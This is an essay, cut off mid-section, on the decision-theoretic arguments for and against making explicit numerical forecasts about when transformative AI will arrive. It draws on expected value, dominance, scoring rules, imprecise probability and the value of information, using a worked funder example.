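# Whether to Make Explicit Probabilistic Forecasts About AI: The Decision-Theoretic Arguments

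## Forecasts, decisions and the terms needed to compare them

Governments, companies, researchers and charitable funders make plans that depend on how fast artificial intelligence (AI) develops, which none of them knows. Some make explicit forecasts, which state a numerical probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as a 30% chance that transformative AI will exist by the end of 2031. (Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress.) Others write only that such AI is "possibly" coming "soon". Choosing between these approaches raises questions in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, as well as practical questions about what it takes to produce forecasts and how other people respond to them.

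A planner who writes "30% by 2031" instead of "possibly soon" is more likely to convey the estimate they had in mind. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalled that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the State Department's planners had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording with him what odds they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

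In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David L. Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers about phrases of this kind. The most common reading of "possibly" was 50%, but only 53% of the analysts gave a figure within ten points of that, and the answers ranged from about 10% to 80%. Respondents also disagreed about "next few years", which 19% took to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five. The analysts agreed more closely on "probably", with 90% giving a figure within ten points of 75%.

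*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a harmful misreading involving the same probability as the example above. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, then wrote in their report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean favourable odds.

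Many analysts still resist expressing probabilities as numbers. Lowenthal, in a textbook that Friedman and colleagues quote, warns that numbers suggest more precision than the analyst has, and asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, other than in conveying greater conviction. The question is fair, and the answer depends on the decision being made.

People can also check a forecast later if it gives a number and a date. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* argues that numbers, unlike hedge words, allow a track record, and quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock: "Fuzzy thinking can never be proven wrong." The forecast event must also be well defined. The AI company Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated that prediction in tighter terms, so that events could prove it true or false, before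 putting its chance at about 6%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to work with, even when a particular one is unlikely.

### Four separate choices

Debates about forecasting often run together four choices: having a credence, stating it as a number, spending effort to improve it, and publishing it.

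A credence is how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who turns down a ten-year project because AI might overtake it has acted on something like a credence, even if she never thought of a number. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* states more generally that rational agents act as if they maximise an expected payoff, but need not calculate it. So even a proof that rational people have credences would leave open whether they should write them down.

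Writing down a probability doesn't communicate it to anyone else. The Joint Chiefs agreed on a number among themselves but failed to convey it to the president.

The case for stating a credence as a number gives little guidance on how much time or money to spend improving it. A month of research is wasted if none of its possible results would change the plan, and in that case an estimate from ten minutes' thought may be enough.

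A funder's private estimate affects only what the funder does, but a public forecast can also affect what competitors, regulators and investors do, because they see it and know that others see it too. A person can therefore accept every argument for forecasting in private and still refuse to publish, and evidence that a published forecast did harm is no reason to stop estimating in private.

### States, payoffs and expected value

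Decision theorists break a choice into parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates them with a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. Her *actions* are her options, taking the umbrella or leaving it. The *states* are the conditions that affect the result but are outside her control, in this case rain or no rain. A *payoff* is a number for how good a result is to her. A dry walk carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting soaked is worth 0, and a dry walk with free hands is worth 10.

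The *expected value* of an action is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If the chance of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it is worth 5 whether or not it rains, so she should take it. The *break-even probability* is the probability at which the two actions have equal expected value. Here, 10(1 − *p*) = 5, so *p* = 0.5, and she should take the umbrella only if the chance of rain is above 50%.

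The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. Suppose instead that getting soaked is worth 2, walking with the umbrella 4, and staying dry without it 8. She ranks the three results as before, but the break-even probability of rain rises to two thirds, so at a 60% chance of rain she should now leave the umbrella at home.

Planning only for the most likely state can lead to a bad decision. The textbook chapter *Modelling Rational Agents* describes someone who finds a mushroom and is 80% sure that it is edible and not a death cap. A good meal is worth +1, hunger −1 and death −100. Eating the mushroom has an expected value of −19.2, compared with −1 for going hungry. The person would need to be about 98% sure that it was edible before eating it made sense.

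### Dominance, and when it fails

Some choices can be made without probabilities. One action *strictly dominates* another if it does better in every possible state. Taking a light umbrella strictly dominates taking a heavier but otherwise identical one, because the walker has to carry it whether or not it rains. One action *weakly dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Taking a sound umbrella weakly dominates taking a leaky one of the same weight, because it is better on a wet day and no worse on a dry one. Dominance arguments are attractive because people can accept them however much they disagree about the probabilities.

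Dominance arguments hold only if the choice does not affect which state comes about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His argument fails because studying affects whether he passes.

Suppose a student values passing an exam at 10 and an evening off at 2, and studying raises his chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.8. Studying then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and not studying has an expected value of 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5. Not studying is worth more if he passes (12 rather than 10) and if he fails (2 rather than 0), but it isn't strictly dominant, because "pass" and "fail" depend partly on what he does and so can't be treated as states.

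The repair is to choose states that his choice cannot touch, namely facts about how the exam result depends on studying:

| | Passes only if he studies | Passes either way | Fails either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Don't study | 2 | 12 | 2 |

Neither choice now dominates the other. Studying gains 8 in the first column and loses 2 in each of the others, so it is better if he gives the first column a probability above 0.2.

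Philosophers disagree about cases in which a choice is evidence about the state but does not cause it. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box holding a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if she foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that you would take both. Taking both boxes dominates, since it yields a thousand dollars more whatever the predictor did. Yet people who take only the closed box tend to end up richer. Causal decision theorists accept the dominance argument and favour taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change a prediction already made. Evidential decision theorists calculate with the probability of each state given the choice, which favours taking only the closed box.

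Forecasters mostly don't need to settle that dispute. Both camps reject the student's argument because studying helps cause the pass. For the same reason, both should reject an argument that publishing a forecast is dominant if that argument treats rivals' behaviour as fixed when publication might change it.

### Grading a forecast

A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading a probability against what happened. A crude rule might give a forecaster one penalty point whenever the outcome she rated less likely occurs, so forecasts of 51% and 99% would get the same grade. The *Brier score*, which distinguishes between such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does.

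A forecaster who cares only about minimizing her expected Brier score does best by stating what she believes. Suppose her credence is *q* and she states *p*. She expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on what she states, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if about 30 of every 100 events she gives a 30% chance happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts, so a single prediction about transformative AI can be given a Brier score but provides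 almost no evidence of the forecaster's calibration.

### A funder with two projects

In this example, a funder can pay for one of two projects meant to help society prepare for transformative AI. The quick project produces results within a couple of years, while the slow one, perhaps founding a research field, needs a decade. Transformative AI counts as "early" if it arrives by the end of 2031. The payoffs are invented solely to show the arithmetic.

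| | Transformative AI comes early | Transformative AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 10 | 4 |
| Slow project | 0 | 10 |

Neither project dominates. The quick one is better by 10 if AI comes early, and the slow one is better by 6 if it comes late. Assume also that neither project changes when the AI arrives, so the states are independent of the choice. If *p* is the funder's credence in early arrival, the expected values are:

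- Quick: 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*
- Slow: 0*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 10*p*

The two projects have equal expected value when 16*p* = 6, so the break-even probability is 0.375. The slow project is better at a credence of 0.3, with an expected value of 7 against 5.8, and the quick one is better at 0.4, with 6.4 against 6.

This answers Lowenthal's question. The funder picks the quick project whether the probability is 6 in 10 or 7 in 10, but a change from 3 in 10 to 4 in 10 reverses her decision.

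The break-even point of 37.5% also shows when a word would do as well as a number. The range that Wark derived for "probably" is 60% to 80%, so an adviser who told the funder that AI would "probably" come early would have settled the decision. "Unlikely", at 10% to 30%, would settle it the other way. "Possibly" would not settle it, because its readings fall on both sides of 37.5%. "Probably not" would settle it if the adviser meant the 10% to 30% found in Wark's survey, but not if the adviser meant the 20% to 40% in the table that Kent proposed, because that range includes the break-even point.

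A funder with a precise probability can still choose the wrong project if her payoff estimates are wrong. If the slow project's payoff in the late case is 8 rather than 10, the break-even probability falls to about 0.29. At the same credence of 0.3, the quick project now has the higher expected payoff, 5.8 to 5.6. A funder whose credence is near the break-even probability might do better to study her projects than to study when AI will arrive.

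### AI timelines in 2026

The funder's *p* is one point on an AI timeline, which is a probability distribution over when AI reaches some stated level. People often quote only the median, the date by which they think AI is 50% likely to have reached that level.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most closely specified timelines. Its forecasts centre on the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028 after three months of new evidence. In August the project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

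The August document, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), includes a model simple enough to work by hand. It tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If the doubling time were ten months, the same calculation would give early 2030. Because the inputs are explicit, a sceptic can identify which one to dispute, which is hard to do when the forecast is only "possibly soon".

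Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the update, ran the group's fuller model with his own inputs and got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Though his group is known for expecting AI soon, his revised forecast leaves a 20% chance of arrival after 2034. Other forecasters put their medians for comparable milestones in the late 2030s or the 2040s.

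The funder cannot copy any of these numbers into her table. Halstead's distribution implies a chance of between 60% and 80% for an Automated Coder by the end of 2031. But the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes all its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, a condition it admits was previously unclear. She has to lower the figure to account for the chance that governments or companies slow progress, and lower it again because an AI that replaces programmers may arrive well before one that doubles the rate of technological progress. The result could be above or below 0.375.

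## Arguments that refusing to forecast is a dominated choice

If the funder can't tell which side of 0.375 her probability falls on, she might ignore AI timelines and pick a project on other grounds. Several arguments are meant to show that refusing to forecast is a mistake however AI develops. If these arguments worked, even someone who thinks AI is unpredictable would have to accept them. Each proves something, but something much weaker than the claim that people should make explicit forecasts.

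### The forecast implied by a choice

The funder has to pick a project whether or not she forecasts. If she maximises expected value and picks the slow one, she is acting as though the chance of early AI is no higher than the break-even probability of 0.375. Proponents argue that since her choice implies a forecast anyway, she should state it so that she and others can examine it.

But her choice reveals only an upper bound on her credence. A funder with a credence of 0.02 would pick the slow project, and so would one with a credence of 0.37. An observer also has to know her payoffs to calculate the bound.

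Offering her a series of bets might narrow the bound. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, considers tickets that pay $1 if some event happens. Someone who knows that a coin is fair will reliably buy a ticket on heads at any price below 50 cents and refuse it at any price above. Mahtani argues that people bet less consistently on an event such as rain in London at midday on a date years ahead. They gladly buy at 1 cent and refuse at 99 cents, but at 45 cents they waver, decide on a whim, and might choose differently if the bookmaker lost the betting slips and came back five minutes later. Their bets imply at most a range of probabilities.

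A funder who doesn't maximise expected value may have no implied forecast. Suppose her rule is to choose the project whose worst result is least bad. The quick project yields at least 4 and the slow one might yield 0, so she picks the quick project whatever she believes about dates. An observer who assumed she maximises expected value would wrongly conclude that she gives early AI a probability above 0.375. Or she might back the applicants with the best record, without thinking about AI timelines.

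The argument is on firmer ground when someone makes several choices that depend on the same event. Suppose the funder picks the slow project, and later has to choose between two more grants. One, a crash programme, pays 9 if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late. The other, an endowment, pays nothing if AI comes early and 10 if it comes late. She picks the crash programme, which makes sense only if the chance of early AI is above about 0.53. No single probability is both below 0.375 and above 0.53, and the inconsistency costs her:

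| | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Slow project and crash programme (her choices) | 9 | 10 |
| Quick project and endowment | 10 | 14 |

The pair of grants she turned down strictly dominates the pair she chose. Writing down a probability the first time would have helped her notice the problem, and it would help even more in an organisation where different people make the two decisions. But she could also have avoided the loss without a forecast, by adding up the payoffs of each pair.

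### Sure losses from incoherent credences

Credences are *coherent* if they obey the rules of probability. Two of the requirements matter most here. Someone's credences that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1, and their credence in an event can't be higher than their credence in a broader event that includes it.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended coherence with an argument about betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that AI will come early and 0.6 that it won't. If her credences set the prices she thinks fair, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AI comes early, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the two tickets will pay out, so she spends $1.20 to get $1 and loses 20 cents whatever happens. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the two tickets from her for 80 cents and collect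 $1.

Coherent credences protect her against any finite set of such bets. If all her prices come from one set of probabilities, each bet has an expected value of zero under those probabilities, and so does the whole collection. A collection that lost money in every possible state would have a negative expected value, so no bookmaker can assemble one.

One objection is that she can decline to bet, or offer less for the second ticket once she has bought the first. Defenders usually answer that the bets only reveal an existing inconsistency. Two tickets that together guarantee a dollar are worth a dollar, but she values that dollar at $1.20 when it is described as two separate tickets.

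That answer seems right to me as far as incoherent credences go, but it does nothing against a person who refuses to forecast.

 The bookmaker needs her prices. Someone who has no credence about early AI, or won't act on one, gives him nothing to work with.

### Inaccuracy from incoherent credences

A person who never bets may still want her credences to be close to the truth. De Finetti used the Brier score to show that incoherent credences fail by this standard as well. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued that this result gives people a reason to be coherent that has nothing to do with money.

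For the same credences, 0.6 that AI comes early and 0.6 that it doesn't, the two Brier scores add up to (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if AI comes early. If it comes late, the two terms swap places and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so they strictly dominate.

The reason is clear if we plot the two credences as a point, with early arrival on one axis and late arrival on the other. The truth is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent credences are the points on the straight line between those corners. The summed Brier score is the squared distance from the credences to the truth. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to that point reduces her squared distance to each corner by exactly 0.02.

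Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version for any finite list of events. Each incoherent forecast has a coherent one that strictly dominates it, while no other forecast even weakly dominates a coherent one. The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the possible truths, so they form a solid shape with the possible truths at its corners. An incoherent forecast lies outside that shape, and the nearest coherent forecast is closer to every corner than it is. For scoring rules other than Brier's, the proof replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a more general measure of the gap between two forecasts, and uses an inequality in place of Pythagoras's theorem.

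An example from Predd and colleagues can be applied to two AI deadlines. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance of transformative AI by 2031 but only 55% by 2035. This is incoherent because anything that happens by 2031 has also happened by 2035. The table compares her summed Brier scores with those of two coherent forecasts. One, 60% by 2031 and 90% by 2035, uses numbers from Predd and colleagues. The other, 75% for both dates, is the coherent forecast nearest to hers.

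| AI arrives | 95% by 2031, 55% by 2035 | 60% by 2031, 90% by 2035 | 75% by both dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2031 | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| 2032 to 2035 | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| After 2035 | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent forecasts beat the incoherent one in every row. Neither beats the other in every row, so she can't use dominance to choose between them and needs evidence about AI instead.

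The theorem holds only for *proper* scoring rules, which, like Brier's, reward a forecaster for stating what she believes. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, not squared, credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation would score 1.0 whatever happened. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score the same, so they would no longer dominate the incoherent pair. Predd and colleagues give a reason to avoid that rule, which is that it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 if she says so, and 0.47 if she says 0.65.

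Their proof also assumes that the penalty changes without jumps as the forecast changes, and that the total penalty is a sum of scores for separate events. Later work relaxes both assumptions. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that others had already dropped the second, and replaces the first with the weakest condition that is sufficient. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, extend the approach to infinitely many forecasts. Under their test, forecasts pass if no rival can beat any finite group of them by some fixed margin in every state. They show that, for a broad class of scoring rules, the forecasts that pass are the same ones that avoid sure loss in betting.

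The mathematics is solid, but a coherent forecast can still be very inaccurate. Someone who gives early AI a credence of 0.01 and late AI 0.99 is coherent, but if AI comes early, she scores 1.96, nearly four times as bad as the incoherent forecast's 0.52.

Becoming coherent doesn't guarantee an improvement either. If the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 keeps the first and cuts the second to 0.4, her score improves to 0.32 if AI comes early but worsens to 0.72 if it comes late. The only coherent credences that would do better in both cases put early arrival between about 0.49 and 0.51, and she may have good evidence against all of those. As with the bets, a scoring rule can't be applied to a person who has formed no credences.

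### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved a related result about policies, which specify what to do after each piece of evidence that might turn up. He compared policies by their expected payoff in each possible state. Suppose there are finitely many states, the decision-maker can randomise between policies, and the set of achievable payoffs is bounded and includes its boundary. Then every policy that is not weakly dominated maximises expected value for some assignment of probabilities to the states. The policies that maximise expected value for some probabilities form a "complete class", meaning that every policy outside the class is weakly dominated by one inside it. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further technical conditions, and the class often has to include limits of such policies.

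Suppose, for example, that the funder could also choose a compromise project that pays 4 if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late. Neither of her original projects dominates it, since the quick one pays only 4 when AI is late and the slow one pays nothing when AI is early. Yet the compromise is not her best option at any probability of early AI. The slow project has a higher expected value than the compromise when that probability is below 0.5, and the quick project does when it is above 0.25. Wald's theorem implies that some mixture must then dominate the compromise. Tossing a fair coin between the quick and slow projects does, with an expected payoff of 5 if AI is early and 7 if it is late. If payoffs scale with money, she could get the same result by giving each project half her budget.

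The theorem shows that a sensible decision-maker's policy must match one that *some* probabilities would recommend. It doesn't show that she must have probabilities herself, though people sometimes read it that way. A funder who refuses to think about AI timelines and always backs the slow project meets this condition, because her policy is the best one for somebody certain that AI will come late. A funder who always backs the quick project meets it too. Neither has written down a forecast, and the beliefs that would justify their policies can't both be right.

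Like the results about coherence, Wald's theorem assumes a complete list of states. But a funder's list might omit a possibility, such as AI that transforms software but stalls everywhere else. She may gain more from improving her list than from refining the probabilities of "early" and "late", and she can't use the theorem to decide which to work on.

### The argument that there is nothing to lose

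Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, is reliable. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, he defended it anyway by comparing us to a patient who will die without an operation, even though the operation may fail. If nature has regularities, we will find them by induction, and if it has none, no method of prediction will work. If some other method, such as consulting an oracle, did keep working, its success would itself be a regularity that we could find by induction. Briesen's *In Defence of Science* states this as a dominance claim, that induction is guaranteed to do no worse than any alternative and may do better.

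One can make a parallel argument for forecasting AI. If AI progress is predictable, people who forecast it will plan better. If it isn't, their forecasts will be worthless, but they will be no worse off than people who never tried. Forecasting would then weakly dominate not forecasting.

The problem with "no worse off" is that forecasting takes effort, and a worthless forecast can do harm if people believe it. A funder who thinks she knows when AI will arrive might drop a project that would have been useful at any date. Suppose a good forecast is worth 20 to her, false confidence in a bad one lowers her payoff by 5, and the effort lowers it by 2 either way. These figures, like the earlier payoffs, are invented.

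| | AI is predictable | AI is unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, if trying were free and harmless | 20 | 0 |
| Forecast, counting effort and false confidence | 18 | −7 |
| Don't forecast | 0 | 0 |

Once she counts the downsides, neither option dominates. If *q* is her probability that AI is predictable, forecasting has an expected value of 18*q* − 7(1 − *q*) = 25*q* − 7, which is positive only if *q* is above 0.28. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider probabilities of AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy, so they would presumably put *q* below 0.28 for forecasts of catastrophe.

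The threshold depends heavily on how she uses the forecast. If false confidence would mean a loss of 20, she needs *q* above 0.55. If she won't be misled by a rough guess, only the effort counts, and the threshold falls to 0.1. If the estimate also takes just ten minutes, and that effort reduces her payoff by 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.005. So the argument comes close to working for quick private estimates treated as tentative. It is much weaker for a year-long project whose results a board will treat as fact, and it doesn't cover published forecasts, because the table leaves out how rivals react.

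Reichenbach's own argument avoids some of these problems because he was defending prediction in general. His patient has no other treatment, but a funder who doesn't forecast AI can still choose projects that would do some good at any date. Feigl points out in *On the Vindication of Induction* that people already rely on induction when they justify ordinary actions. A prospector who looks for gold presupposes that there is some in the area. Similarly, a funder who says that forecasting has little downside for her relies on experience of what forecasts cost and how people misuse them, and that experience might show the opposite. Reichenbach's guarantee also concerns the long run, in which a method has time to correct its mistakes, whereas transformative AI will arrive only once.

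### Ranges instead of numbers

Someone could accept all the results about coherence and still think that a single number is too precise. *Imprecise probability* replaces that number with a range or set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests picturing the set as a committee in which each member has complete and coherent credences. The committee believes only what all its members agree on. A funder whose probabilities for early AI range from 0.2 to 0.6 believes that it is more likely than rolling a six, but has no view on whether it is more likely than drawing a red card.

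Isaac Levi, one of the main defenders of this approach, says that even someone who has made up their mind may judge clearly and coolly that a definite number "would be unwarranted and arbitrary" on the evidence available (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the field its name, likewise held that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence. A forecaster who says "20% to 60%" because she hasn't thought hard enough might narrow the range with another afternoon's work. But if Levi is right, in some cases no amount of thought would narrow it, and only new evidence could.

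One argument for ranges is that ignorance is hard to express as a single probability. Suppose a forecaster knows only that some measure of AI progress doubles every 4 to 12 months. If she spreads her credence evenly over those doubling times, the chance that it doubles in under 6 months is 25%. But she could describe the same ignorance as one to three doublings per year. If she spreads her credence evenly over those rates, the chance of more than two doublings a year, which is the same event, is 50%. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, regards this kind of conflict as perhaps the hardest problem for precise credences. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that imprecise credences do better at meeting three demands together: avoiding sure loss, learning from evidence, and ignoring irrelevant differences in how the problem is described.

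Another argument comes from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet that a marble drawn from the urn is red than that it is blue, and would also rather bet that it is *not* red than that it is *not* blue. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires it to be less likely. Someone who gives blue a range of probabilities from 0 to two thirds, and is wary of bets whose odds she doesn't know, can reasonably have both. Critics reply that these people may just be suspicious of whoever filled the urn.

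Ranges make decisions harder when they include the break-even probability. If the funder's range is 0.05 to 0.3, every member of the committee favours the slow project, so narrowing the range to a single number would not change her choice. If it is 0.2 to 0.6, the members disagree and she needs a further rule, of which Chandler lists several. Under *maximin*, she compares the lowest expected value that any member gives each project, and picks the quick project because its lowest is 5.2 and the slow project's is 4. Under *maximax*, she compares the highest values, and picks the slow project because its highest is 8 and the quick project's is 7.6. More permissive rules let her pick any project that at least one member thinks best, so here she could choose either.

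### Elga's bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no such rule is acceptable. He imagines offering someone two bets on the same proposition, one straight after the other:

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

She knows from the start that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and will learn nothing new in between. Accepting both bets guarantees her $5, so it strictly dominates rejecting both. Someone with a precise credence will always accept at least one, since Bet A is worth taking below 0.6 and Bet B above 0.4. But if her credence is a range from 0.1 to 0.8, a permissive rule allows her to reject Bet A because it has a negative expected value at 0.8, and then Bet B because it has a negative expected value at 0.1, leaving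 her with nothing.

Planners can make the same mistake. A ministry might reject a programme that is worthwhile only if AI comes late, because AI could come early, and the next month reject one that is worthwhile only if AI comes early, because AI could come late. Each decision seems prudent on its own, but adopting both programmes might have guaranteed a gain.

Elga considers several ways to rule this out and rejects them all. The bettor could act as if her credence were 0.45, the midpoint of her range. But then she should value a ticket paying $100 at exactly $45, and if the evidence doesn't support an exact probability, it is hard to see how it could support an exact price. Her range could instead narrow when she acts, so that rejecting Bet A leaves her with 0.6 to 0.8 and she then accepts Bet B. That would mean changing her opinion about the weather because of which coat she had put on.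 She could also plan to accept Bet B if she rejects Bet A. But when she faces Bet B, she can win or lose the same money on it as if she had never been offered Bet A, and money is all she cares about, so Elga sees no reason why the plan should bind her.

Some defenders of imprecision accept the result. Levi thought that a rational person need not use the same probabilities for both choices. Elga admits that he has no further argument against this, and asks readers whether someone who turns down both bets seems rational to them. Few will probably say yes, but Chandler is right that this is weak support for ruling out every form of imprecise credence. Chandler also proves that at least one well-known imprecise rule satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong,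 and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices.

The most damaging reply is that someone who follows maximin passes Elga's test if she thinks ahead. By Mahtani's calculation, if she has already accepted Bet A, accepting Bet B guarantees her $5, while rejecting it has a lowest expected value of −$5, so she would accept. If she has rejected Bet A, accepting Bet B has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, compared with zero for rejecting it, so she would reject. She can foresee this when she is offered Bet A, so she is in effect choosing between both bets and neither, and she takes both. Elga concedes the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

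He adds that maximin can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose the same person can win $15 if a fair coin lands heads and lose $10 if it lands tails. The bet has an expected value of $2.50, so she wants it. Before she bets, someone offers to tell her whether the coin matches the proposition, where a match means heads and true, or tails and false. If she hears that they match, heads is exactly as likely as the proposition, so her credence in heads goes from 0.5 to the range 0.1 to 0.8. If she hears that they don't, it goes to the range 0.2 to 0.9. Either way, the bet's lowest expected value is now negative and she will refuse it. Since she can foresee that, she would pay up to $2.50 not to be told, which makes maximin an awkward rule to recommend to anyone planning for AI.

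Mahtani makes a different objection to the maximin reply, which is that it works only if the person can predict what she will do when she is offered Bet B. People with imprecise credences tend to waver and choose on a whim, and that wavering is a large part of why anyone thought their credences were imprecise. A theory in which they reliably follow maximin therefore does not describe them. Mahtani thinks the proposals about plans and sequences of choices may still succeed if their defenders can answer Elga's objections.

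People who decide where to give money still disagree about this. The forum post *subjective probabilities should be sharp* relies on Elga to dismiss the argument that we are too unaware of our actions' consequences for an impartial altruist to have reason to prefer one action to another. Elga's paper can't support that dismissal, given what he later conceded about maximin. Even if he is right, his conclusion concerns perfectly rational agents, and he says that two of them might have different precise credences on the same evidence. So he gives a funder no reason to trust any particular number.

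Ranges are, however, hard to grade. A forecaster whose credence in rain runs from 0.5 to 0.7 can't tell which report would get the best expected score, because the answer depends on which credence in that range she uses. Several authors have proved that, under various conditions, no scoring rule always makes it best for her to report her true range. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace the difficulty to this indecision and propose that the person using the forecast help resolve it. The user tells the forecaster which methods she might use to turn the range into a decision, such as averaging or planning for the worst case, and how likely she is to use each, then picks one of them at random to calculate the score. The forecaster then does best by reporting her range truthfully, but a funder who asks for a range must first work out how she might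 act on it.

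## What a forecast is worth to someone deciding alone

Dominance arguments don't require the funder to think about AI timelines, but expected value gives her a better reason to do so. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if the information might change what the decision-maker does. His theorem applies to one decision-maker whose forecast affects nobody else, so we assume for now that the funder keeps her forecast private.

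With a credence of 0.3 that AI will come early, she would pick the slow project, which has an expected value of 7. If she could find out when AI was coming, she would pick the quick project if it was coming early and the slow one if it was coming late, and get 10 either way. Perfect information is therefore worth 3 to her, and no forecast of the date can be worth more than that.

Real forecasts are fallible. Suppose an adviser will tell her either "early" or "late", and is right 80% of the time in each case. The four combinations have these probabilities:

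| | Adviser says "early" | Adviser says "late" |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes early | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| AI comes late | 0.14 | 0.56 |

The adviser says "early" with probability 0.38. If he does, her credence in early AI should rise to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63, which is above her break-even probability of 0.375, so she switches to the quick project. If he says "late", her credence falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.10, and she stays with the slow one. Her expected value before she hears from him is 0.24 × 10 + 0.14 × 4 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.56 × 10 = 8.56, which is 1.56 more than the 7 she would expect without his advice.

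### Why free information can't lower expected value

The proof is easiest to follow with the expected value of each project after each answer:

| | After "early" (probability 0.38) | After "late" (probability 0.62) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 7.79 | 4.58 | 5.80 |
| Slow project | 3.68 | 9.03 | 7.00 |
| Better of the two | 7.79 | 9.03 | 8.56 |

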